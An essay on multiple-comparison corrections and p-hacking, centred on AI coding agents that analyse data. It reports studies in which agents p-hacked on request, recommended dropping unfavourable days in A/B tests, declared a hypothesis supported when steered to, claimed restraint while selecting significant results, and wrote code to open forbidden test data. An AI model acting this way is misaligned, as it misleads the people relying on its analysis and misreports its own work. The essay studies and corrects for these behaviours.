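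The same paper includes a real experiment with an impossible conclusion. Undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and the analysis showed that the Beatles song had made them nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Simmons and colleagues first gave a short account in which every sentence was true, then printed a fuller one. They had also used a third song, collected many other measurements, and checked the results after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

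A reader can count the possible specifications for a hypothesis by listing the decisions that the research question did not settle and multiplying the number of options for each. The breakfast study, with five yes-or-no choices, had 32. The number that someone actually fitted can differ, and a written plan is a poor guide to it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared human research teams with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. All of them used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The human teams' filed plans implied an average of 9.8 specifications each, but the teams delivered 1.8 times as many because they added robustness checks that they had not documented. Claude Code planned about 20 per run and delivered about 53, with one run reaching 107. Codex delivered about as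 many as it planned on average, but its runs varied from 2 to 58.

### Abandoned runs

Sometimes a researcher discards a whole study. A laboratory may run an experiment five times with small variations and write up only the one that worked, and the published paper will not show that the other four existed. Someone using an agent can do the same by closing the session and starting again.

Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code do the immigration task twenty times, with no memory of earlier runs. In two of the runs, it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Suppose a user wants the hypothesis supported and starts a new run each time the answer is no. If each run has a 10% chance of a favourable verdict, the user will need ten runs on average and has a 65% chance of getting one within ten (1 − 0.9^10). The run they keep would contain about 53 specifications, out of more than 500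 in a ten-run search.

Selection can also happen after the runs are over. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had six agents work together on open research questions for hundreds of rounds, then had another agent condense the results into a report of about 8,000 words. On two questions with no published answer to compare against, the researchers screened the output for potentially interesting findings, checked the promising ones, and reported those that were new or coincided with other recent work. They disclose this and have published all the agents' dialogues, so a reader can find out what they passed over. Without the dialogues, a reader would see only the findings that survived both the agent's summary and the researchers' screening.

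### Analyses that nobody ran

A researcher may truthfully answer that they tested one hypothesis with one analysis of one dataset. The p-value can still be too low if the choice of analysis depended on what the data looked like, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013). The title refers to the many defensible analyses the researcher could have chosen for that dataset.

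Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported that women are more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. They accept that the researchers were not fishing for results, but the researchers still had to decide which shades counted as red, which days of the cycle counted as fertile, which women to include, and whether to combine their samples or compare them. If pink had shown nothing and red had shown a strong effect, testing red alone would have seemed an equally natural test of the same idea, and the researchers would still have run only one analysis.

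The test statistic T(*y*; φ) depends on the data *y* and the specification φ. A researcher on a fishing expedition computes T(*y*; φ) for many values of φ and reports the best result. The researcher Gelman and Loken describe computes it only once, but φ itself depends on the data, so the statistic is T(*y*; φ(*y*)). Different data might have led to a different φ, but the usual p-value calculation holds φ fixed at the value used for the observed data.

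Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give a small example that can be worked out exactly. An agent has two possible analyses and reports only one. It chooses the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the p-value that the first analysis would give. So if *p* is 0.02 it nearly always reports that analysis, and if *p* is 0.70 it does so 30% of the time. When there is no effect, all values of *p* are equally likely, so the agent picks the first analysis half the time overall. Among the occasions when it does, the probability that *p* is at most *u* is

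(*u* − *u*²/2) / (1/2) = 2*u* − *u*².

For *u* = 0.05 this is 0.0975, so a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one almost twice as often. This happens even though the reader sees only one analysis and it is calculated correctly.

An obvious difficulty with Gelman and Loken's argument is that nobody can check it. The researcher can't go back, forget the data and see what they would have done with different numbers. Their own opinion on the matter is a guess, and they have an interest in the answer. An AI agent can be reset, though, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure the dependence. They keep the code for the analysis that the agent reported and run it on many smaller random samples of the original data, which costs almost nothing. Then they sort the samples into those where the analysis looks at least as good as it did originally and those where it looks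 worse. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, analyses some samples from each group, and they record whether it chooses the same analysis again. From this they estimate a ratio, which they call the selection multiplier:

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is as low as the reported one) / (chance of choosing it overall).

If λ is 1, the agent would have reported the analysis whatever the result. If λ is 2, the agent was twice as likely to report it because the p-value was low. Multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for this. In the example above, λ is 2 − *u*.

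The samples have to look like real data. Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the common technique of drawing people with replacement, because it puts duplicates in the data and their agents often reacted to anything unusual. The method also needs the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often. An agent given a vague instruction, such as to find something interesting, may choose a different analysis on nearly every sample.

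### What AI analysts do

On simulated data with no real effects, Gunsilius and colleagues asked four leading agents for one compelling and defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported the best would need about 15 of them to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. The request invited a search, so these figures don't apply to an agent given a precise question, but people often make open-ended requests like this one.

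Asher and colleagues (2026), in the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, tested how the two agents behave when somebody wants a particular result. In 640 runs, the agents analysed data behind four published findings that were close to zero. An honest analysis of such data should find little, so a sizeable effect is a sign of searching. The agents could refuse requests to p-hack, but some ways of framing the request led them to search for significance anyway.

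*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's employees with A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they behave. The agent chooses which procedures to run, while fixed code computes every number. Every table and figure in the company's standard reports must also come from a recorded analysis. These measures were meant to stop the agent from making up numbers, but they don't control which numbers it selects. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Some employees also got it to look for favourable periods, or for reasons to leave out an inconvenient date.

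Daley and colleagues do not give the number of sessions involved, so we can't tell from their report how common this is. They worry about it because each new metric, breakdown or time window used to take an analyst's time, and now takes one request and a few seconds. The company has started auditing finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions or extensions of the experiment made after someone had seen the results. Under the audit, people may search as much as they like to find a fault, but not to justify launching a product. The decision to launch should depend on criteria fixed before the experiment began.

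Alizadeh and colleagues found that an agent can also reach a different conclusion from much the same numbers. They repeated their immigration task with an added instruction to favour results that agreed with the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The average share of estimates in a run that was significant in the expected direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The instruction affected Codex much less, and its count rose from 3 to 5.

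The change came mostly from Claude Code leaving out an explicit rule for reaching a verdict. Under the neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans had included one, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be negative and significant, and ten of its conclusions had quoted a rule set in advance. Under the new instructions, only two conclusions did. Twelve of the 20 plans now contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended by declaring support. Claude Code rarely stated a rule and then loosened it. A complete list of the regressions would not have revealed this change, so someone reconstructing a search also needs to find out how the analyst turned the results into a verdict, and whether they settled on that rule before seeing the results.

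A stated belief had less effect than an instruction. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents an opinion against immigration without asking them to favour it, the agents changed some of their methods, but their estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached opposite conclusions after reading opposite beliefs. Part of the reason may be that Miao's agents had to choose one specification out of a hundred, so a preference could affect the result, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run. The models were also different, and Gunsilius and colleagues think the newest ones resist this kind of steering, so findings about how agents behave may not hold for later versions.

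### What a log records

A coding agent normally leaves a log, in order, of the commands it ran and the output it received. This is better evidence than a person's memory, because researchers forget analyses that went nowhere, and after months of work they may sincerely remember the final specification as the one they always intended to use. The log still includes the abandoned analyses. A reader can see, for instance, that the agent dropped people on migraine medication right after an analysis that included them gave p = 0.08, which would be hard to establish about a human researcher.

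The agent's account of its work is less reliable, even when it is in the same log. Gunsilius and colleagues found agents that selected strongly while claiming they did not. In one test on the immigration data, an agent (GPT-6-Luna) explicitly tried to restrain its search and was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis if its result was significant. Other agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests, but they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data, so the corrections did not work properly. It is safer to count the analyses in the executed code and ignore how the agent describes them.

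The log covers one session, but a search can be spread over many. If twenty employees each ask an agent about a different metric in the same experiment, each log will contain only one test, yet there is a 64% chance that at least one of them finds a significant result when nothing has changed. The person who reports that result may not know that the other nineteen asked. A user who closes a disappointing session and opens another also splits the search across logs. To find these searches, an organisation has to group its logs by dataset, across all users. It also needs to record what people did with the output, such as the manual screening in Du and Chung's project.

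An agent's logs don't record what it learned in training. Suppose an agent is analysing a well-known public survey, and its training data included papers based on that survey. It may go straight to an association that one of those papers reported, using the same variables and exclusions. The log would show one hypothesis and one specification, but the original researchers may have tried hundreds on the same data, and their search would weaken the case for the agent's result too. If the papers used other data, the agent's knowledge is a legitimate reason to expect the association, just as a human expert's would be.

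Replaying an agent does not show whether it already knew the published result, because every copy has had the same training. An agent that always chooses the published specification will have a selection multiplier of 1, which makes it look perfectly disciplined. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's famous 1994 minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. This may be because it was careful or because it knew the paper.

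Researchers can reduce the problem by testing agents on questions whose answers appeared after the agents' training ended. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) sorts the papers its two agents had to reproduce by whether they came out before or after each agent's training cutoff. Du and Chung withheld the published findings from their agents and turned off web access. For two questions, they also compared the agents' discoveries with papers released after the models' cutoffs. These precautions help in evaluating agents, but a health service that wants an answer from its existing survey cannot choose a question the agent has never read about. It can at least ask whether anyone has published results from that survey.

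### The survey agent's log

Suppose the health service now opens the log of the session that produced the breakfast finding. It finds that the agent fitted five specifications for each association: a plain comparison; one adjusted for age and sex; one adjusted for age, sex, sleep and income; one that left out people taking medication for the complaint; and one that used a stricter definition of the habit. The agent kept the lowest p-value for each association and reported the lowest of those. With 200 associations and five specifications each, it ran 1,000 tests.

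If nothing in the survey were related and the 1,000 tests were independent, about fifty would have p-values below 0.05, and the smallest would average 1/1,001, almost exactly the 0.001 that the agent reported. Before opening the log, the reader would have compared that 0.001 with 0.005, the average smallest p-value among 200 such tests. But the five specifications for each association use mostly the same people and answers, so their results tend to agree. The search was therefore equivalent to somewhere between 200 and 1,000 independent tests, and the count alone isn't enough to tell where.

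The log also helps show which tests the agent would have run if the data had been different. If the agent wrote the whole grid of 1,000 tests in one script before seeing any results, it would probably have run the same grid on a different set of answers, so 1,000 covers what it would have tried. The search would be harder to count if the agent had started with one specification for each association and fitted more only where the first result looked promising. Some of the 200 associations would then have one test in the log and others might have twenty, and a different survey would have led the agent to run extra tests on different associations.

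Replaying the agent would take many runs here because the original request was to look for anything of interest. If none of the associations were real, an agent that always took the lowest p-value would choose breakfast and migraine in only about one of every 200 surveys. A thousand replays would produce about five matches, and fewer if the specification also had to match.

The log shows whether the agent looked at mealtimes and the timing of headaches before it proposed that a long fast was responsible, because it includes every command that used those columns. It can't show whether a colleague had already run the agent on the same survey and found nothing they liked. To learn that, the health service would have to find out who else had access to the data, then ask them or search the logs from their accounts.

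## Correcting for the number of hypotheses tested

With the log open, the health service can work out how often luck alone would produce a finding as striking as the agent's. If none of the associations is real, each test has a 0.999 probability of giving a p-value above 0.001. Over 200 independent tests, the probability that at least one p-value comes out at 0.001 or lower is

1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18,

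and over the 1,000 tests in the log it is 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63. An agent that ran the same search on a survey with nothing in it would therefore report a finding at least this good somewhere between one time in five and two times in three. Statisticians have turned this kind of calculation into rules for what a researcher may claim after many tests, and the rules differ in the kind of error they limit.

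### Making any false claim unlikely

Under the Bonferroni correction, the researcher divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests and a threshold of 0.05, an association needs a p-value of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Equivalently, the researcher can multiply each p-value by the number of tests and keep the threshold at 0.05. The breakfast finding then has a corrected p-value of 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. With 1,000 tests, the corrected value is 1, the largest a probability can be.

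The proof is short. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of these has a probability of α/m of passing the stricter threshold by luck, and the probability that at least one does so cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one false claim) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*, where the family is the set of tests that the correction covers. The bound holds however the tests are related, because adding the probabilities counts any overlap more than once, so the sum is never less than the true probability. This double counting is also why the Bonferroni value of 0.2 is slightly higher than the exact 0.18.

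Sture Holm published an improvement on the Bonferroni correction in 1979. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects.

Family-wise control suits a short list of claims where each mistake is serious, such as the benefits a drug company may print on a label. But it misses many real effects, especially when the list is long.

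### Limiting the share of false claims

Someone screening thousands of genes for a follow-up experiment can live with a few false leads if most of the leads are good. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false claims among those declared true. If R is the number of claims and V the number of false ones, the rate is the average of V/max(R, 1) over repetitions of the study. (The maximum makes the share zero when there are no claims.)

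Their procedure starts by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher chooses a target rate q, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value satisfies

p(k) ≤ k × q/m,

and declares the first k associations real. To see why this works, imagine declaring everything with a p-value of *t* or less. Luck supplies at most m × *t* of those claims on average, so if there are k of them, the false share is roughly m × *t*/k or less. The procedure picks the longest list for which that estimate stays within q.

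In the survey, with q = 0.05 and one test for each association, the threshold for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.00025. The breakfast finding has the smallest p-value, but it is above 0.00025. It could still pass if a larger p-value met its own threshold. If the fifth smallest were 0.00125 or lower, for example, the five associations with the smallest p-values would all pass. Whether the procedure supports the breakfast link therefore depends on rows of the table that the agent left out.

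If none of the associations is real, every claim is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of making at least one claim. At a rate of 5%, the survey would produce no claims 95% of the time.

The guarantee applies to the whole list, and entries near the cutoff are false more often than those at the top. An agent that applied the procedure, got twenty associations, and reported the most surprising one would be picking an entry more likely than average to be false.

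An agent can also game the procedure by padding the list of tests. Suppose it added four well-known associations, such as the one between smoking and coughing, each with a minuscule p-value. There would be 204 tests, the breakfast link would rank fifth, and its threshold would be 5 × 0.05/204 = 0.0012. The link would pass, although the evidence for it had not changed.

### Testing a stream of hypotheses

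Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an agent that runs continuously may never reach a last test, and its users want answers as they come. Online methods set a threshold for each test as it comes up and never revise earlier decisions. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a research system around LORD, an online method that Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari developed.

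LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. The researcher chooses a target rate α, a starting budget W₀ smaller than α, and a declining series of positive numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that adds up to 1. The threshold for test number *t* is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ),

where the sum runs over the times τ of all earlier discoveries. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery pays some back.

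Sargsyan works through an example with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005. The first threshold is 0.00027, and the first hypothesis passes with p = 0.00009. This discovery raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis, with p = 0.048, would pass an uncorrected test but fails here. The third threshold drops to 0.00057, the third hypothesis passes with p = 0.00001, and the fourth threshold rises to 0.00290.

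After a long run without discoveries, the thresholds become tiny. With the same settings, if the breakfast link were tested hundredth and nothing before it had passed, its p-value would have to be about 0.000002 or lower. Anyone using an online method should therefore test the most plausible hypotheses first, and must choose the order without looking at the results. The guarantee also requires that each test's threshold depend only on past results and that the p-values of the true null hypotheses be independent of the others.

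A simulation shows how much these rules reduce the power to detect real effects. Sargsyan generated 2,000 hypotheses, of which about 200 were real, and averaged the results of 100 runs without correction and 100 runs with LORD. The figures below for the other two rules follow from the p-value distributions in that simulation.

| Rule (target 5%) | Real effects found, of 200 | False claims | False share |
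|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | under 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |
| LORD | 58 | under 1 | 1.1% |

Without correction, two in five claims are false. Bonferroni's correction removes nearly all of the false claims, but also two-thirds of the true ones. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure finds almost twice as many real effects as Bonferroni's but leaves about four false claims, so it is better when someone will check the list afterwards.

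### Why correlated tests need less correction

The calculations of 18% and 63% assumed independent tests. Overlapping tests tend to produce false positives together, so a weaker correction is enough. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, but dividing the significance threshold by the full number of tests can be far too strict.

If the agent's five specifications for each association were equivalent to two independent tests, the search would amount to 400 tests, and the chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.001 or lower by luck alone would be 33%. But the 200 associations overlap too, since people who skip breakfast may also sleep less and drink more coffee, so the true chance could be below 18%, the figure for 200 independent tests.

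The health service can account for the overlap between the tests by rerunning the search on shuffled data. It keeps each respondent's twenty habits together and ten complaints together, but randomly reassigns the sets of complaints to different people. This breaks any link between habits and complaints while preserving the correlations within each group. Because some specifications adjust for age and sex, it should shuffle only among people of similar age and the same sex. It runs all 1,000 tests on the shuffled survey, records the smallest p-value, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is 0.001 or lower is the corrected p-value for the breakfast finding. This method doesn't require an estimate of the number of independent tests, but it does require repeating the whole search, which is easy if the agent ran a fixed grid and hard if it improvised.

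### The bump at 750 GeV

Particle physicists correct for searches in much the same way. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, two experiments, ATLAS and CMS, record what comes out of proton collisions. If an unknown particle decays into two photons, physicists can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and directions. In a graph of photon pairs by mass, many such decays would show up as a bump at the particle's mass, above a smoothly falling background of ordinary collisions. The physicists don't know the mass in advance, so they look for a bump across a wide range of masses.

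In December 2015, both experiments announced a bump at around 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists express p-values in standard deviations, or σ. A result of 3σ corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 740, and 5σ, the customary standard for a discovery, to about 1 in 3.5 million. According to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), the first announcements put the *local significance* at 3.9σ for ATLAS and 2.6σ for CMS. Local significance describes how unlikely a bump that large would be at that particular mass if there were only background, and 3.9σ corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 21,000.

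The *global significance* measures how unlikely a bump this large would be anywhere in the range searched. The ATLAS Collaboration calculated it in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) by simulating many datasets containing only background. In each one, it searched for the best-fitting bump, allowing the mass, width and size to vary, and recorded the smallest p-value. Comparing the real result with these p-values gave a global significance of 2.1σ, or a probability of about 1 in 56. Searching masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and widths up to 10% of the mass therefore made such a bump about 370 times more likely than the local figure suggested. The CMS Collaboration reported a similar drop in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). After combining its 2015 data with earlier data, it found a local significance of 3.4σ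 and a global one of 1.6σ, and said it needed more data to determine the origin of the excess.

Many theorists were more hopeful because two experiments had found a bump in the same place. ATLAS's global p-value for a bump anywhere was 0.018, and CMS's local p-value in December for a bump where ATLAS had seen one was 0.005. Combining them with Fisher's method for independent p-values gives about 0.0009, or 3.1σ. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) also put the combined global significance above 3σ and called it "strong evidence for new physics". A later review, *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (2016), estimated the combined local excess at about 4σ and subtracted about 1σ for the search, assuming that a bump could have appeared in about a hundred other places.

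The significance also depends on the curve chosen to represent the background, and the correction for searching many masses did not cover this choice. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, found that a more flexible curve reduced ATLAS's local figure from 3.9σ to 2σ. But Kavanagh (2016), in *Re-examining the significance of the 750 GeV diphoton excess at ATLAS*, tried a range of curves and got a figure close to the original.

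New data ended the argument over the excess near 750 GeV. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) found no excess near that mass in its 2016 data, which was about four times as much as it had collected in 2015. Adding the new data to the 2015 data reduced the local significance there from 2.9σ to 0.8σ. When the 2012 data was also included, it fell from 3.4σ to 1.9σ. The largest bump in the new data, at 620 GeV, had a local significance of up to 2.7σ. After correction, its significance was less than 1σ, about what physicists would expect from background alone. The ATLAS Collaboration (2017), in *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states*, analysed more than eleven times as much data as it had in 2015 and also found no significant deviation.

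### The odds that the finding is real

Calculating the probability that either finding is a fluke requires Bayes' theorem and an assumption about how many of the associations are real. Neither the 1 in 56 for the bump at 750 GeV nor the 18% for the survey is that probability.

Suppose exactly one of the 200 links is real, with nothing to indicate which, and the test has 80% *power* at the 0.001 threshold, meaning that a real link would produce p ≤ 0.001 in 80% of surveys. Before the survey, the odds that the breakfast link is real are 1 to 199. A result of p ≤ 0.001 is 0.8/0.001 = 800 times as likely if the link is real as if it is not, so the odds become 800 to 199, or about 4 to 1.

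Counting gives the same figure. In a thousand surveys of this kind, the real link would pass in 800. The 199 other links would be tested 199,000 times in total and pass 199 times by luck. So about four in five of the associations that pass are real. The number of tests matters because it affects how many pass by luck, as Keynes's supporters would expect.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one survey in five contained a real link, there would be 160 real passes for every 200 lucky ones, so the odds would be slightly worse than even. If instead the agent kept the best of five independent specifications for each association, there would be about one lucky pass per survey rather than 0.2, and the odds would again be around even.

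The 4 to 1 odds also apply to any p-value that passes the threshold, but the agent's was exactly on it. Real links of this strength usually give p-values well below 0.001, so a result that only just passes is weaker evidence than a typical pass. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a p-value of exactly 0.001 is about 79 times as probable for the real link as for a null one. The odds are then 79 to 199, so the probability that the breakfast link is real is about 28%. For a reader who started from a one in five chance, it would be about 95%.

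### The inflated best score

Searching exaggerates the size of the winning result as well as its significance. Suppose that N candidates are equally good and that someone scores each with a random error that follows the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The average of the highest score is

E(max) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the curve at x and Φ is the area to its left. For one candidate this is 0. For ten it is 1.54 and for a hundred 2.51, so the best of a hundred identical candidates appears to be two and a half standard deviations better than it is. The growth is slow, and the average never exceeds √(2 ln N).

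The breakfast link has this problem too. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to an estimate about 3.3 standard errors from zero. If none of the 200 associations were real, the strongest would still be about 3 standard errors from zero on average. If the link does exist, it is probably weaker than the survey's estimate, and correcting the p-value does not change that estimate.

The same thing happens to rankings of AI models. On the Chatbot Arena website, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test several private variants of a model there, publish the best score, and retract the rest. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants made the highest score about 50 points higher than it was without private testing. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point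 lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons. In another simulation, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better family because its developer submitted several variants and the competitor submitted only one.

How misleading this is depends on why the variants' scores differ. The winner's lead is partly deserved if some variants are better, but if the scores differ only because different people happened to vote, the lead is luck and will shrink as more votes come in. The winner's expected advantage over the average variant is its measured advantage multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If that share is one half, a measured advantage of 50 points implies an expected advantage of 25. A reader can make this adjustment only if the company discloses how many variants it tested and how they scored.

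### Whether to correct at all

In 1990 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published "No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons". He objected to the assumption behind the corrections, that chance might account for everything in the data. He argued that scientists study nature because they expect regularities in it, and that discounting results because there were many of them will make researchers miss real ones and penalise them for testing more hypotheses. He preferred to report each association without adjustment and let further work identify the false leads.

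Perneger made related complaints about Bonferroni's method in particular. It protects against wrongly rejecting the claim that all the null hypotheses are true, but researchers rarely want to know whether that claim holds. It also makes the meaning of a result depend on how many other things the researcher happened to measure. He recommended describing which tests were done and why.

Both have a point, and the table of simulated results shows how many real effects a strict correction can miss. But their advice works only if readers can see every association tested. If a researcher publishes all 200 and labels them as leads, readers know how to treat them, and a cheap follow-up study can identify the false ones. The survey agent published only one. Rothman's argument also assumes that someone will do the follow-up before anyone acts on the lead, but a health service might put the breakfast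 finding in a leaflet next month.

A deeper objection comes from the *likelihood principle*, which holds that data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes them. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets nine heads and three tails. If they had planned to toss it twelve times, the probability of at least nine heads from a fair coin is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If they had planned to stop at the third tail, the probability of needing at least twelve tosses is 67/2,048, or 0.033. The plan therefore determines whether the p-value is above or below 0.05. Yet for a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the probability of the observed tosses is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under both plans, so supporters of the principle say that the evidence is the same.

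By the same reasoning, the survey's evidence about breakfast comes only from the answers about breakfast and migraine, not from the other 199 tests. If the tests are independent, even knowing that the agent reported the smallest p-value makes no difference. The probability that the other 199 tests gave larger p-values than this one is the same whether or not the breakfast link is real, so it cancels when we compare the two possibilities.

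The count is still useful to a Bayesian. A reader who sees only the finished report may assume that the agent had a reason to look at breakfast, and so give the link a fair chance of being real before seeing the data. Learning about the 200 tests undermines that assumption. The other results also indicate how common real links are in this survey. If only about ten of the 200 have p-values below 0.05, few or none of the links are likely to be real, and the breakfast link should start with a low probability. Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima (2012) recommend fitting all the comparisons in a single model that pulls extreme estimates towards the rest, which makes a separate correction mostly unnecessary.

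Deborah Mayo rejects the likelihood principle because it leaves out how easily a procedure can mislead. A researcher who keeps collecting data until p < 0.05 is certain to reach that threshold eventually, even when there is no effect. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. A claim passes such a test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false.

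Severity explains the contrast between Peirce's poets and the urn. If the true proportion of black tickets were 0.55, drawing 620 in 1,000 would be a 4.4σ deviation, so the claim that the proportion is near 0.62 has passed a severe test. Peirce was bound to find some property the poets shared, so finding one did not test his claims. In the survey, if there were no link, a single test would have had a 99.9% chance of giving a less impressive result than p = 0.001. For the best result of a search, that chance falls to 82% with 200 independent tests and 37% with 1,000.

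Not every search reduces severity. In 2006, Mayo and the statistician David Cox gave the example of searching a database for a person whose DNA matches a sample from a crime scene. If an innocent person has a one in a billion chance of matching, a search through a million people has only about a one in a thousand chance of producing a false match, and each person who doesn't match is one fewer suspect. Severity depends on the probability that the search would produce a false answer, which the number of comparisons alone does not determine.

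### Which tests belong together

All of the formulas depend on m, the number of tests in the family, but none of them determines which tests to count. If the family is every test in a paper, dividing the tests equally between two papers halves the correction. If it is every test in a scientist's career, the correction grows with each new test, so the same result counts for less later in the career.

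A workable rule is to include every test that could have led to the claim being judged. The agent would have reported any of the 200 associations and used any of five specifications, so all 1,000 tests belong. A neurologist who wanted only the breakfast row and had chosen the specification beforehand has a family of one. The twenty employees each asked an agent about a different metric without knowing about the others, but their tests form a family of twenty if the company hears only from the one with good news.

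Whether a correction is needed also depends on the wording of the claim. Suppose a drug company tests its product against both pain and fever. If it will claim success when either test succeeds, it has two chances of a false positive and should correct for them. If it will claim success only when both succeed, it needs no correction, because a false claim requires a false positive on a symptom the drug doesn't affect, which happens at most 5% of the time. This is close to Rubin's view that the error rate depends on the inference the researcher formally states.

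Deciding which tests to count still takes judgment. The global significance at 750 GeV covered the masses and widths in one search, but ATLAS and CMS carry out hundreds of searches for other particles, so chance alone should produce a few 1-in-56 results. The 5σ convention exists partly to allow for this. It is crude, but it means nobody has to count every search that a physicist might have done.

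### Error control inside AI systems

Agents tend to apply corrections inconsistently, so some researchers no longer let them decide whether to apply one. In Sargsyan's system, the only function that can run a test also counts it against the LORD budget, and a program that tries to bypass that function will not compile. The agent proposes hypotheses and writes code, while fixed code calculates the p-values and compares them with the thresholds.

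The system must also ensure that the p-values are valid, because LORD assumes they are. In one trial, Sargsyan tested five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. A common method that reuses overlapping portions of the data gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of them, small enough to pass the LORD thresholds. A proper test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for all five. When there was no difference, the common method falsely detected one 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the proper test.

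An agent that reads the test data while developing its idea can also invalidate the p-value. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to get the highest score it could and to load any test data it could find, it wrote code to open the forbidden file every time. Every attempt failed when the code ran in an environment without that file. Sargsyan tested this environment separately, and the finished research pipeline does not yet use it.

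In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Among methods that relied on an agent's judgment without statistical tests, the estimated false discovery rate ranged from 40% to nearly 100%.

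Their remedy uses *e-values*. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against that hypothesis in a fair game. A p-value can become an e-value through the formula E = κ × p^(κ−1), for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. An agent can multiply the e-values from successive rounds of testing, so three such rounds give 125. It then declares the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

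k × E(k)/K ≥ 1/q,

The e-value version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure corrects for the largest number of hypotheses the agent may test. It controls the false discovery rate however the hypotheses are correlated, which suits an agent whose ideas overlap. When Madras and colleagues spent half of each method's queries on exploring and half on testing with this procedure, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

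Part of that loss comes from having to fix K in advance. An agent that allows for 200 hypotheses but tests 50 must meet a threshold four times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues designed a method, DISCO, that uses the number actually tested. In its standard form, the part of the system that picks the next hypothesis doesn't receive the target model's answers, only which of a few broad bands each hypothesis's evidence has reached. The results therefore have little influence on how many hypotheses the agent tests. DISCO stayed within the 10% limit and found more true patterns than the comparable methods with the same limit.

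The survey agent could run under similar rules, but someone would still have to check its individual tests. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 425 tasks based on published analyses and teaching materials. Each task had a dataset and one hypothesis, and the agent chose the test. With two possible verdicts to choose from, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the reference verdict on 58.3% of the harder tasks. It matched the verdict and also got a p-value close to the reference value on only 30.5% of them. Some of the mismatches may reflect a different but defensible method, and newer models may do better. The tasks did not include correcting for several hypotheses.

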